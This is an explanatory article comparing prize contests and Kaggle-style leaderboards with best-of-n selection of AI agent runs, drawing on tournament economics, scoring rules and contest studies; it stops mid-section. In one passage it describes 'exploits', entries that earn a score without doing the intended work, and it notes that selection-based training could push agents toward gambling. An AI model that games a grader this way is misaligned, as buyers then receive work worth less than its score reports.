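# Prize contests and leaderboards compared with best-of-n selection of AI agent attempts

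## Prize contests, public leaderboards and best-of-n selection

Prize contests and best-of-n selection are both ways to get one good piece of work by collecting several attempts and keeping the best. Economists have studied contests for decades, often calling them tournaments. Best-of-n selection is common with AI agents, programs in which a language model writes code, runs it and revises it with little human help.

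A firm that wants a faster database engine (the software that stores its records and answers queries about them) can hold a prize contest. It publishes some sample queries and pays whichever team submits the fastest engine that still returns correct answers. Or it can give the same job to an AI agent eight times, starting fresh each time, then time the eight engines and keep the fastest. Either way, the firm ranks the engines and uses one.

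Both plans have close counterparts in practice. SIGMOD, the database research group of the Association for Computing Machinery, runs a programming contest for student teams. In one recent edition, teams had to write fast code for joins, which match rows from different tables, on four families of processor (ACM SIGMOD, 2025). *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) consists of 26 long engineering tasks for AI agents, several of which involve making data software faster. One concerns OxiLite, a database built on the widely used SQLite. Each of fourteen models attempted every task eight separate times.

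### Basic terms

In a *contest*, several entrants submit work and their rewards depend on how the entries rank. A contest is *winner-take-all* if only the top-ranked entry earns a reward. ACM SIGMOD's 2010 contest came close to this, giving the team with the winning query engine 5,000 dollars and an invitation to a research visit in Paris. ACM SIGMOD (2018) also rewarded the runner-up, offering 7,000 dollars for first place and 3,000 for second.

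Cash is often only part of the reward. On Kaggle, the largest platform for machine learning competitions, entrants also compete for medals and recognition (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025, *Kaggle Chronicles*). A winner-take-all model therefore simplifies most real contests, but it is still useful.

The *buyer* is the person or firm that sets the task and uses the winning entry. A student contest has organisers and no real buyer, but it works the same way. The *grader* is the fixed procedure that gives each entry a *score*. It may consist of tests, a metric, a simulator or another AI model acting as judge. For example, according to ACM SIGMOD's *Task Details* (2025), the servers in the 2025 SIGMOD contest ran unit tests on each new version of a team's code, then some test queries, and timed a larger set of queries only if the code had passed.

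According to ACM SIGMOD's *Final Results* (2025), the organisers produced the final ranking by running 983 queries five times on each of eight servers and averaging the five runs. They then took the geometric mean of the eight averages, so halving the runtime on a slow server helps a team exactly as much as halving it on a fast one. The winning team's overall figure was 2.67 seconds and the runner-up's was 7.03 seconds. One of the fourteen listed teams has no overall figure because its program ran out of memory on one server.

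The *true value* of an entry is what it is worth to the buyer in use. For the firm in the example, that means the time and hardware the engine saves on real customers' queries, less the trouble of maintaining it. No grader measures this directly. The score is an estimate, and a simple way to write the relation for entry *i* is

score *sᵢ* = true value *vᵢ* + error *eᵢ*

with both quantities on the same scale and higher numbers better. The error has several sources. Timings wobble from run to run, the test queries may happen to suit one engine's design, and the grader may overlook something the buyer cares about, such as whether anyone can read the code.

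*Best-of-n selection* means running *n* attempts at one task and keeping the one with the highest score. The buyer sees the scores *s₁* to *sₙ* and receives the true value of the highest-scoring attempt, which may not be the largest true value among the *n*. The related quantity *max@k* is the expected highest score among *k* attempts. Researchers use it to measure how well a model can do with repeated attempts, and sometimes as a training objective.

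Raw measurements such as seconds or bytes must be put on a common scale before they can be averaged across tasks. For each task, Cole and colleagues use a baseline *b*, the result of the starting solution, and a ceiling *c*, an estimate of the best attainable result. An attempt with raw result *r* scores (*r* − *b*)/(*c* − *b*), cut off at 0 and 1. An attempt no better than the starting solution therefore scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

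### How a Kaggle-style leaderboard works

Many contests show entrants a running table of scores while they work. Kaggle, founded in 2010 and owned by Google since 2017, made one version of this practice standard. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Kaggle staff, defines an AI competition as a task that independent teams attempt in parallel within a fixed period and that is scored by an objective evaluation function.

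In the classic format, the task is prediction. Suppose the database firm wants to forecast which queries will run slowly. It publishes a training set of queries labelled "slow" or "fast", and a test set whose labels it withholds. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an entry as a list of predicted labels, one for each item in the test set. The organiser can't tell from the list how the team made its predictions.

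Kaggle randomly splits the test set into a public part and a private part. Entrants must submit predictions for every item, and the items are shuffled together so that entrants should not know which part each belongs to. According to *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), Kaggle scores each submission on both parts but shows only the result on the public part, the *public score*, on the live leaderboard. When the contest closes, Kaggle releases the result on the private part, the *private score*, which decides the winner, so the team leading the public leaderboard may not win.

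The public share of the test data varies widely between contests. Roelofs and colleagues list a speech recognition contest with 3,171 public test items and 155,365 private ones, so its live leaderboard used about 2% of the test data. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, the public share was 30%. Because the split is random, the public and private parts differ only by chance, and the private score is a fair check on the public one as long as nobody has received feedback from the private part.

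The host sets most of the rules. According to Google's (2024) guide to running a Kaggle competition, the host chooses the metric, the share of the test data used for the public leaderboard, how many submissions a team may make each day, and how many it must select for the final ranking. The trading firm Optiver, for example, allowed five submissions a day and two final submissions in its contest on predicting price volatility, under rules that HeroX reproduces. It split $100,000 among the top ten places, with $25,000 for first. Daily limits restrict how much a team can learn from the live scores. Blum and Hardt note that Kaggle also limits, to some extent, the precision of the scores it shows.

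A contest for a database engine needs a different format because the entry is a program, not a list of answers. Kaggle's code competitions use an equivalent format. Sculley and colleagues explain that entrants submit their models and the platform runs them on hidden data without network access. SIGMOD's 2025 contest worked in much the same way. Teams could submit new code as often as the queue allowed and see their ranking on a live leaderboard, and the organisers evaluated the last version each team committed before the deadline.

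The organisers deliberately made the final evaluation different from the live one. During the contest they timed the code on four known servers, and for the final ranking they added four secret ones, according to ACM SIGMOD's *Task Details* (2025). They also warned teams to expect a larger set of queries with different predicates (the conditions that filter the rows), according to a copy of their *Announcements* (2025). This is a harder check than a random split. An engine could do worse in the final because the servers and queries had changed, even if its author had ignored the leaderboard.

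### How the two arrangements differ

Agents in a best-of-n run usually have no leaderboard. In Cole and colleagues' setup, each agent receives a working starting solution, documentation and a set of cases to test against, and has 4 to 18 hours, depending on the task. A separate program then grades the finished work on cases the agent never saw. An attempt's *development score* is its score on the cases the agent was given, and its *hidden score* is its score on the unseen cases.

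These correspond roughly to the public and private scores on Kaggle, but agents usually have more access than Kaggle entrants. An entrant gets one number for each submission and never sees the public labels. An agent can usually see the provided cases, sometimes with the answers, and can run its own tests on them as often as time allows. Cole and colleagues also point to engineering benchmarks in which agents can query the grader's simulation while they work, which is closer to a live leaderboard with no daily limit.

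If the buyer picks among the eight engines by development score, the hidden cases don't affect the choice. *Oracle selection* means choosing the attempt with the best hidden score in hindsight, which gives the most that any selection rule could gain on those cases. The best-of-eight figures on the *OWE-Bench* leaderboard come from oracle selection.

| | Prize contest | Best-of-n selection |
|---|---|---|
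| Who are the entrants? | People or teams who decide to enter | Separate runs of an AI agent that the buyer starts |
| Do they choose their effort? | Yes, including whether to take part at all | Only within the buyer's limits; an agent may stop early |
| Are the entries independent? | Partly; teams work apart but see scores and may share ideas | Yes, if the runs share no information, but one model's habits can recur in all of them |
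| What feedback do they see? | On a live leaderboard, a public score for each submission | Results on the provided cases, normally without hidden scores |
| Who pays for losing entries? | The contestants, who bear their own costs | The buyer, who pays for all *n* runs |
| Must the buyer accept a winner? | Usually, if the rules promise a prize to the top eligible entry | No, the buyer can discard every attempt |

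The table's entry on independence needs the most care. Contestants bring different training, tools and hunches, so their entries can differ widely, but they also influence one another. Google advises hosts to encourage discussion and code sharing early in a competition. Eight runs of an agent are statistically independent if the buyer keeps them apart, but a blind spot in the underlying model may turn up in all eight engines, and more runs would not add a different kind of entrant.

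The buyer's costs also grow differently with the number of attempts. With a fixed prize *W*, the buyer pays *W* whether five teams enter or fifty, plus the cost of running the contest and grading the entries. The losing teams are not paid for their work, which in SIGMOD's 2025 contest could mean five weeks of programming between the opening of the evaluation server and the final deadline. With an agent that costs *c* per run, the buyer pays *n* × *c* for *n* attempts, plus grading.

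In the runs by Cole and colleagues, model charges across all 26 tasks averaged $105.08 per attempt for Claude Fable 5.2 and $1.37 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Eight attempts would cost about $841 and $11 respectively, before hardware. Because the tasks were very different, these averages give only a rough idea of what eight database engines would cost.

Contest rules tend to commit the organiser in advance to accepting a winner. Under the rules Bias Variance Labs published for one competition, if a potential winner is disqualified, the entry with the next highest private score takes its place. A firm that has run an agent eight times hasn't promised anyone that it will accept one of the results. If all eight engines look unsafe to install, it can keep the old one and write off the cost of the runs.

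### Four effects behind a high score

Suppose the winning engine posts a very good time. Four different things could have contributed, and they call for different explanations.

A prize can change what teams do before there is anything to score. A team that stands to win money may decide to enter, work longer or try a bolder design. This effect depends on the entrants caring about the reward, and the buyer could remove it by paying every team the same fee. An AI agent does not collect the prize, so whether being selected can matter to it in a comparable way is a separate question.

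The highest score among eight engines is at least as high as their average, whatever motivated the people or agents who built them. Selecting the top entry also produces the *winner's curse*, the tendency of its score to exceed its true value because favourable errors help an entry win. This effect disappears with a single attempt because no selection takes place.

Entrants can adapt to feedback only if they see scores while they can still change their work. A team may use these scores to find real improvements, but it may also fall into *adaptive overfitting*, which is using the scores of earlier entries to fit later ones to chance features of the test set. An organiser can prevent this kind of overfitting by withholding scores until the deadline, and it cannot occur in eight agent runs that never see the grader's output.

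The remaining effect is the *exploit*, an entry that earns its score without doing the intended work. An exploit can occur in a single attempt, without a prize or leaderboard. The organisers of SIGMOD's 2025 contest guarded against one obvious exploit. They timed the set-up step and the queries, so any work a program did before the set-up step would not have been timed. The *Announcements* prohibit teams from running their own code before the set-up step and from giving that step access to the data or the queries.

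## How a single prize affects effort

A prize motivates an entrant only to the extent that extra work raises that entrant's chance of winning. With many rivals, extra work usually raises that chance less, so a large contest can lead everyone to work less hard. But the buyer uses only the best entry, and more entrants make an exceptionally good one more likely. Much of the economics of contests concerns this tradeoff.

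### A contest between two entrants

Lazear and Rosen (1981) built the standard model in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* to explain how firms pay their executives. In their account, a company president's high salary motivates everyone who hopes to become president. The same mathematics applies to two programmers, Ann and Ben, who each write a database engine in the hope of winning a prize.

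Each chooses a level of effort and then has good or bad luck:

output = effort + luck

Luck averages zero, and Ann's luck is independent of Ben's. The organiser sees both outputs but can't tell how much of either came from effort. The programmer with the higher output receives *W₁* and the other receives *W₂*, whatever the margin. Effort *x* costs *C*(*x*), and each additional unit costs more than the last.

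Ann wins if her lead in effort is larger than Ben's lead in luck:

Ann's effort − Ben's effort > Ben's luck − Ann's luck

Let *g* be the probability density of the right-hand side, the difference in luck. If Ann raises her effort by a small amount *d*, her chance of winning rises by about *d* times the value of *g* at her current lead. The extra effort is worth (*W₁* − *W₂*) × *g* × *d* to her and costs *C′*(*x*) × *d*, where *C′* is the marginal cost of effort. She stops adding effort when the two are equal. Ben faces the same problem, so in equilibrium both choose the same effort, the lead is zero, and

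(*W₁* − *W₂*) × *g*(0) = *C′*(*x*)

The term *g*(0) measures how likely the two contestants are to have nearly equal luck, which is the only case in which a little more effort changes the winner. If luck varies widely, near ties are rare and a given prize induces less effort.

Only the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes affects effort. Adding $1,000 to both would make the contest more attractive to enter, but entrants wouldn't work harder. Both entrants work to gain an advantage, but their efforts offset each other, so each still has a 50% chance of winning.

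The model works only when luck has a fair amount of influence on who wins, so its formula doesn't apply to a contest decided by effort alone. Lazear and Rosen note that if luck hardly matters, there may be no pair of effort levels that both entrants would want to keep.

### Why pay by rank?

Employers can motivate people without paying them by rank. Lazear and Rosen show that if workers don't mind risk and employers compete for them, the best tournament produces the same effort as paying each worker the full value of their output. A bonus for anyone who beats a fixed standard can also produce that effort.

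The case for ranks therefore depends on what an employer can measure. Telling which of two outputs is better is often easier than measuring how good each one is. Firms can count a salesperson's sales, so they usually pay by the amount sold. An executive's effect on profits is much harder to isolate, so firms compare candidates and promote one. Similarly, a buyer may easily see which of two engines is faster without knowing what either is worth.

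Paying by rank also removes the effect of luck that all the entrants share. If the test queries are unusually hard, every engine slows down. Paying by speed would then punish all the programmers for something outside their control, but the ranking might not change. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, studied this case with workers who dislike risk. They found that the best tournament beats the best individual contracts if the shared shock varies enough, but that individual contracts are better when there is no shared shock.

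### From two entrants to many

Lazear and Rosen analyze the case of two entrants, and the same reasoning extends to *n* entrants. Suppose the winner receives a prize *V* and the losers receive nothing. Luck is normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, and effort *x* costs *x*²/2, so the marginal cost is *x*.

An entrant's extra effort now changes the result only if the entrant is almost level with the best of the *n* − 1 rivals. Write *f* for the density of one person's luck and *F* for the probability that it falls below a given value. When everyone makes the same effort, the density of such a near tie is

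∫ *f*(*u*) × (*n* − 1) *f*(*u*) *F*(*u*)ⁿ⁻² d*u*

The second factor is the density of the best luck among the rivals. Integrating by parts, and using the fact that the slope of a normal density is −*u f*(*u*)/*s*², turns this into

(1/*s*²) ∫ *u f*(*u*) *F*(*u*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*u*

Now *n f*(*u*) *F*(*u*)ⁿ⁻¹ is the density of the best luck among all *n* entrants. Its average is *s* × *m*(*n*), where *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. The integral is therefore *s* × *m*(*n*)/*n*, and the density of a near tie is *m*(*n*)/(*n* × *s*). Multiplying by the prize and setting the result equal to the marginal cost gives

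effort = *V* × *m*(*n*)/(*n* × *s*)

All the entrants make the same effort, so the luckiest one wins. The expected quality of the winning entry is this effort plus *s* × *m*(*n*). For a prize of 100 and luck with a standard deviation of 10, the results are:

| Entrants | Effort of each | Luck of the luckiest | Quality of the winning entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 14.2 | 16.0 |
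| 50 | 0.45 | 22.5 | 22.9 |

With 50 entrants, each makes about a sixth of the effort that two entrants would make. The winning entry is still much better, because the best of 50 strokes of luck is worth far more than the lost effort. (A third entrant does not even reduce effort in this example. Each person's chance of winning falls, but there is one more rival whom a small improvement might overtake, and the two changes cancel exactly. Effort starts to fall with the fourth.)

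The advantage of a large field shrinks when luck matters less. If the standard deviation is 5, effort doubles and the best luck halves. The winning entry is then worth about 8.5 with two entrants, 10.7 with eight and 12.1 with 50. Going from two entrants to 50 adds 3.7, compared with 14.5 in the table.

In these figures, luck adds real quality, as when a programmer hits on a better design. If luck were only grading error, the entrants would choose the same efforts, since they care only whether they win. But the buyer would receive only the effort, worth 2.8 with two entrants and 0.45 with 50, so a large field would leave the buyer worse off than a small one even if entry cost the buyer nothing.

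### Entry limits and the number of prizes

Many economists have advised organisers to keep contests small, and two of the works most often cited for this are Taylor (1995) and Fullerton and McAfee (1999). *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) explains that both found that limiting the number of competitors in a winner-take-all contest raises each competitor's effort in equilibrium. In Taylor's model, entrants pay for one try after another and stop when their best result passes a threshold. An entrant who faces many rivals has less reason to pay for another try.

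Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, report that in some models the ideal number of entrants is just two. They also mention that the organiser has to evaluate every entry, which is a more practical reason for a limit.

*Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a recent and very general version of the result. If the organiser has a fixed budget and wants to maximise the highest effort by any single contestant, the best design admits two people and gives the whole budget to the winner. Compared with an open winner-take-all contest among *n* people, this raises the highest individual effort by a factor that grows in proportion to the logarithm of *n*.

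This conclusion depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the organiser knows everyone's ability before the contest and admits the two most able people. The second is that effort alone determines rank. Nobody can win with an unexpectedly good idea, so additional entrants would add only competition, which two people already provide. The result may not hold if the organiser picks two entrants at random or if nobody knows how to solve the problem.

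The number of prizes also depends on what the organiser wants. Liu and colleagues cite Moldovanu and Sela (2001), who found that when contestants know their own ability but not their rivals', a single prize maximises total effort if each extra unit of effort is equally burdensome. Under the same assumption about effort, but with a shortlist, Liu and colleagues find that the organiser should split the money equally among everyone on it except the person who comes last. In a large field, the ideal shortlist contains at most about 32% of those who registered.

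Total effort is a sensible aim for a sales manager, who benefits from every sale. A buyer who will install one database engine benefits only from the best entry, whose quality may come from effort, ability or luck.

Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, analysed a contest of this kind, in which a firm posts a technical problem and rewards the best solution. Boudreau and colleagues credit them with combining two separate lines of research, on incentives and on the benefits of trying several approaches in parallel. Adding solvers weakens each solver's incentive to work hard but raises the expected best result for a given amount of effort. Whether free or limited entry is better depends on the model's parameters. The benefit of parallel attempts makes the ideal contest larger than it would be if only incentives mattered.

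### Evidence from TopCoder

Boudreau and colleagues tested this trade-off with data from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. In its regular algorithm contests, participants had 75 minutes to solve three problems. The company divided them into virtual rooms of up to 20 people and ranked them within each room. Participants earned more points for a solution the sooner they submitted it, but none if it failed the tests.

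The rooms created a natural experiment because competitors in different rooms worked on the same problems at the same time, but some rooms had fewer people. This was partly because the number who registered did not divide evenly and partly because some people did not turn up. From 2004, TopCoder assigned people to rooms at random. The data cover 645 problems from 2001 to 2007 in the stronger of two divisions, which makes 9,661 contests if each problem in each room counts as one.

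The average score in a room was about 283 points, and it fell by about 5 points with each additional competitor. This estimate changed little when Boudreau and colleagues controlled in more detail for competitors' skills. Going from 15 competitors to 20 would lower the average by about 25 points, or 9%. Scores fell throughout the distribution, but the highest score in the room fell less than the others, as one would expect if more competitors also bring more chances of an excellent solution.

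Which effect was stronger depended on the problem. TopCoder's staff label each problem with the areas of knowledge it draws on, and about half the problems have only one label. These tend to have a standard solution. In one, people had to work out how far a stack of overlapping playing cards could reach over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. A problem with several labels, about passing and shooting in a basketball game, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 submitted a program that passed.

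Extra competitors reduced effort on the more predictable problems by enough to outweigh the benefit of more attempts. They reduced effort less on the uncertain problems, and the additional attempts more than made up for it, so the best score improved. This fits the simple model, in which having many competitors helps more when luck plays a larger part.

The study can't show a buyer whether two entrants would do better than eight, because almost all the rooms held between 15 and 20 people. Boudreau and colleagues also had to infer effort from scores, since everyone had the same 75 minutes. Money was not the main reward, as only about a third of the contests offered cash, and TopCoder's executives saw little difference in performance in those that did. Participants also cared about their public ratings, which some employers consulted.

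### How a live leaderboard affects effort

In the models so far, entrants choose their effort without seeing how their rivals are doing. On Kaggle, they can see the public scores and decide each day whether to continue. A strong leader may discourage others from continuing or show them that they need to do more work, and we can't tell from theory alone which reaction will dominate.

Lemus and Marshall studied 57 large Kaggle contests, with an average of 894 teams and an average prize pool of about $30,000. They found signs of both reactions. Teams were more likely to stop submitting the further they fell behind the leader. After a submission that clearly raised the top public score, total submissions fell by about 2%, but teams that went on to finish in the top ten submitted about 5% more.

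All 57 contests displayed their leaderboards, so Lemus and Marshall built a model to estimate what would have happened without them. In the model, entrants arrive at different times and have either high or low ability. After each submission, an entrant learns the cost of making another and decides whether to continue or quit for good. Each new score is a random draw from a distribution that depends on the entrant's ability. Lemus and Marshall estimated the costs and distributions separately for each contest, then calculated how entrants would behave if they could see their own scores but not their rivals'.

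On average, the live leaderboard raised the number of submissions by 21% and the top score by 1.7%. Most of the extra submissions came from high-ability entrants, who stayed longer. Without a leaderboard, a strong entrant might stop after a good score, unaware that somebody else had a better one. In about 20% of the contests, however, the model predicted a lower top score with a leaderboard than without. Leaderboards increased participation most where submissions were expensive relative to the prize and where strong entrants' scores varied widely, so that the lead changed often.

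A contest can also attract a lot of unpaid work. By these estimates, the average submission cost about $171, and in most of the contests the entrants' combined costs were larger than the prize.

Lemus and Marshall then ran a randomised experiment with 220 students at the University of Illinois, whom they divided into 44 ten-day contests of five people each. Contestants tried to predict the values of an unknown function, and the winner of each contest received a $50 gift card. Half the contests, chosen at random, had a live leaderboard.

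Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, and those without one received about 8. Their top scores were also higher, by 0.057 on a scale where the average top score was 0.192. These effects are much larger than those in the model, but the comparison was different because students without a leaderboard received no feedback, not even their own scores. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning which predictions worked rather than from a change in motivation.

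In the Kaggle data, public scores were an imperfect guide to who would win. The team that led the final public leaderboard won only 29 of the 57 contests, although the winner was among the top three in 79% of them. The correlation between public and private scores across the contests was 0.99, but that figure covers all submissions, including many poor ones, and close rivals at the top can still change order when the correlation is that high.

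### Interim prizes and delayed feedback

A prize that depends only on the final ranking gives people little reason to work early, because rivals still have time to overtake them. Late in the contest, they may have little reason to work because the top score is already too high to beat. In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, Lemus and Marshall (2025) asked whether organisers could do better by awarding some of the money before the contest ends.

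The manuscript version, Lemus and Marshall (2023), uses the same 57 Kaggle contests but models only the top ten players in each. The best of the simple designs they tried gave one prize to the first player to reach a milestone score and another to the final leader. Compared with a single final prize from the same budget, this design raised submissions by 36.5% on average but the top score by only 0.047 standard deviations. The organiser could instead use it to match the single prize's results with about half the money.

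Those gains assume that the organiser knows enough about the contest to choose the milestone well. When Lemus and Marshall imposed the same milestone and the same split on every contest, the increase in submissions fell to 8.5%. Awarding six prizes at regular intervals to whoever was leading was safer, because it increased submissions by about 30% even when every contest used the same rules.

They also ran an experiment with 405 students in 81 groups. Each group competed for $100 over 11 days. Some groups had a single final prize. Others split the money, with $70 for the final leader and $30 either for the leader after nine days or for the first person to reach a milestone. The milestone prize reduced the winning entry's prediction error by 0.054, about a third of the average. The prize after nine days made no clear difference. Neither design significantly changed the total number of submissions,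 although both seemed to shift work towards the early days.

*Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026) models a contest in which each player works towards a single breakthrough, which either happens or doesn't. In the best design, the organiser tells players nothing in the early phase, not even whether they themselves have succeeded, which at first looks opposed to live leaderboards. After a cutoff date, the organiser tells players of a success at once and lets them stop. The prize is awarded by a kind of raffle in which an early success counts for more than a late one.

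Silence helps at the start because players who have already succeeded carry on working. Keeping them at work later would be more expensive, because a higher reward for late success gives players a reason to delay their effort, and the organiser would then have to raise the rewards for early success too.

Ely and colleagues' results disagree with the Kaggle results less than they appear to. Ely and colleagues maximise total effort, including the work of people who have already had their breakthrough and can't have another. A buyer who needs one good solution gains nothing from that work. On Kaggle, an entrant with a good score can still improve it, and a rival's better score may motivate them to try.

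### Repeated runs of one model

All these results depend on people deciding how hard to work in view of their chances. Repeated runs of an AI agent don't have to involve any such decision. If a buyer samples from a fixed model and gives every run the same instructions, tools and time limit, the quality of one run has the same distribution whether the buyer starts two runs or 50. The copies do not lose heart as their number grows. (Telling an agent that it is competing, or training it on rewards that depend on selection, could change its behaviour, but the number of runs alone does not.)

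In the formula for the winning entry, the effort term stays constant as runs are added, and only the luck term, *s* × *m*(*n*), grows. The incentive argument for limiting a contest to two entrants therefore doesn't apply to agent runs. Effort per run would fall only if the buyer reduced it, for example by dividing a fixed budget of computing time among more runs. Otherwise, the reason to stop adding runs is their cost.

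## Why winner-take-all rewards risk-taking

Entrants in a contest choose how much risk to take as well as how hard to work. A programmer can refine a familiar design that is sure to run fairly fast, or try a new one that might be much faster or might fail. If only first place wins a prize, the better choice is the design more likely to get the top score, even if its average score is lower.

### A forecasting contest with one prize

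A forecaster can make an entry riskier just by changing a number. Suppose the database firm asks Ann and Ben for the probability that its new engine will be ready by June. Ann believes the probability is 70%, and she knows that Ben will report 75%. The firm scores them by squared error. If Ann reports *r*, her loss is (1 − *r*)² if the engine is ready and *r*² if it is late, and a lower loss is better. Her expected loss is

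0.7 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.3 × *r*² = 0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)²

This is smallest when she reports exactly what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if it has this property for every possible belief. If the firm paid Ann according to her score, she would do best to be honest. A single prize for the lower loss changes her choice:

| Ann's report | She beats Ben if the engine is | Her chance of winning | Her expected loss |
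|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | late | 30% | 0.2100 |
| 76% | ready | 70% | 0.2136 |
| 100% | ready | 70% | 0.3000 |

Ann more than doubles her chance of winning by adding six points to her forecast, and her expected loss hardly changes. A report of 100% wins just as often as one of 76%, so the prize gives her no reason to keep the exaggeration small. Ben can also exaggerate, and if both think the engine will probably be ready and a coin toss settles ties, the only pair of reports that neither would want to change is 100% from both. The firm would then learn which outcome they think is more likely, but not how likely they think it is.

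*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) studies forecasters who care about their scores but also want to beat a rival. It finds that they should typically exaggerate their reported probabilities towards 0 or 1. A decision maker who understands this can correct for it, but only if the reports still vary with what the forecasters believe.

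Changing to another proper scoring rule would not solve the problem. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proved in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that no contest rule can always make honesty strictly the best choice unless it picks the winner partly at random. With one yes-or-no event and a given report from Ben, any report from Ann has one of only four results: she wins whatever happens, never wins, wins only if the event occurs, or wins only if it doesn't. She could hold infinitely many different beliefs, so many different reports must give her the same result, and she has no reason to prefer the honest one among them.

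### Basketball forecasts on Kaggle

Every year, Kaggle runs a contest on the American college basketball tournament. Entrants give a win probability for every possible pairing of teams, and Kaggle uses logarithmic loss to score the predictions for games that take place. Logarithmic loss penalizes confident mistakes more severely than squared error does.

Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, built one model of the games and another of his rivals' entries. As Witkowski and colleagues recount from an interview with him, he then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, the places that carried prizes. He beat more than 440 competitors, according to *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, an article by his employer, Battelle. One victory is weak evidence that the strategy works, because luck matters so much in this contest. Landgraf put his chance of a top-three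 finish the following year at about 4%.

*To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition*, by 2016 entrant adamwlev, describes a simulation that helps explain why an accurate forecast may not win. All 900 simulated entrants knew the true odds of every game. The first submitted those odds, and each of the others added slightly more random noise than the one before. Over 700 simulated tournaments, the entrants who added the least noise had the best average rank. But the 88 most accurate entrants never won any money, because a few of the many noisier entries were always lucky enough to beat them.

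Exaggeration alone did not help in this simulation. When entrants moved every forecast towards the favourite by different amounts, the entrant who reported the true odds earned the most. This is probably because exaggerated entries still resemble one another, whereas noise scatters them in many directions. Ann needs only to move past Ben's forecast when he is her sole rival, but an entry competing with hundreds of others has to differ from most of them and turn out to be right.

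Some real entrants seem to have gambled in this way. Arfa (2015), whose team came 79th out of 341 in that year's contest, advised entrants to adjust their predictions for a few games by hand. He noted that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had done so. Kaggle allowed each entrant two entries, so they could submit both an honest forecast and a gamble.

### Lotteries that make honesty pay

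Witkowski and colleagues designed two contests that restore the incentive to be honest. The first, which they call ELF, awards the prize by a lottery in which better forecasts have better odds. For a single event with *n* forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

Scores lie between 0 and 1, and higher is better. With squared error, the score is 1 minus the loss. Ann's report changes her own score but not Ben's, so her chance of winning is highest when her expected score is highest, which happens when she reports her true belief. The method of subtracting Ben's score from Ann's comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), which applied it to payments instead of chances of winning.

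In the example, Ann would expect to win 50.1% of the time with an honest report and 49.9% with a report of 76%. Honesty is now better, but the contest is close to a coin toss. Under the formula, nobody's chance can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster would win a contest with 100 entrants at most 2% of the time.

When there are several events, ELF averages each forecaster's chances of winning across them. Honesty remains the best choice even if the events are related or Ann thinks Ben knows more than she does. A more accurate forecaster always has a better chance than a less accurate one. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, no other rule with both properties picks the more accurate forecaster more often. ELF requires a score with fixed upper and lower limits, so it can't use Kaggle's logarithmic loss.

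The second design, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100%, as long as that forecaster's lead in accuracy doesn't shrink towards zero. This guarantee requires the events to be independent. The incentive to be honest also requires that learning about one event would not change forecasters' beliefs about another. Basketball doesn't fit this assumption well. As Arfa pointed out, a low-ranked team that wins its first two games has shown it is better than people thought, which should change the forecast for its next game.

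I-ELF may also need a very large number of events. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, Ann always reports 70%, and Ben always reports 75%. I-ELF would need more than 400,000 events to pick Ann with 95% probability. Comparing their total squared errors would take about 900 events, but it would give them a reason to change their reports.

### When the buyer wants risk

Exaggeration makes a forecast less useful, so a buyer of forecasts has good reason to discourage it. But a buyer who wants one fast engine may prefer entrants to gamble.

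Suppose there are two ways to build the engine. The safe method always scores 70, while the risky method has a 20% chance of scoring 90 and otherwise scores 50, for an average of 58. If seven rivals all use the safe method, an eighth entrant who also uses it ties with them and has an equal 12.5% chance of winning. Using the risky method would raise that chance to 20%. An entrant who cares only about the prize will therefore choose the risky method, despite its lower average.

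The buyer benefits from this choice too, because if a single risky entry fails, the buyer loses nothing and can use one of the safe engines.

| Risky entries | Safe entries | Chance that at least one scores 90 | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0% | 70.0 |
| 1 | 7 | 20% | 74.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 74% | 84.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 79% | 85.8 |
| 8 | 0 | 83% | 83.3 |

Eight risky entries are much better than eight safe ones, but seven risky entries and one safe one are better still, because the safe entry guarantees the buyer 70 if all the risky ones fail. With only a few entries, making them all risky can be worse than playing safe. Three risky entries have an expected best score of 69.5, slightly below the safe entry's 70, while four have 73.6.

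In a contest, the buyer can't choose how many entrants use the risky method. If seven of the eight entrants gamble, the one who plays safe wins whenever all seven fail, which happens 21% of the time. Each gambler wins only 11% of the time, so one of them would do better to switch to the safe method. Nobody gains by switching when six gamble and two play safe. With 13 or more entrants, everyone gambles. A buyer who runs an AI agent eight times can ask for the risky method in seven runs and the safe one in the eighth, although training that rewards the best of several attempts might lead the agent towards risky methods anyway.

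All this assumes that a score of 90 reflects a better engine. If every risky engine were instead worth 50 and scored 90 only when the test queries happened to suit it, eight risky attempts would still have an expected best score of about 83. But the buyer would always get an engine worth 50, which is worse than the safe method would provide. Eight risky attempts are worth more than the safe method only if at least about 60% of the 90s reflect a better engine.

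### When entrants gamble and when they imitate

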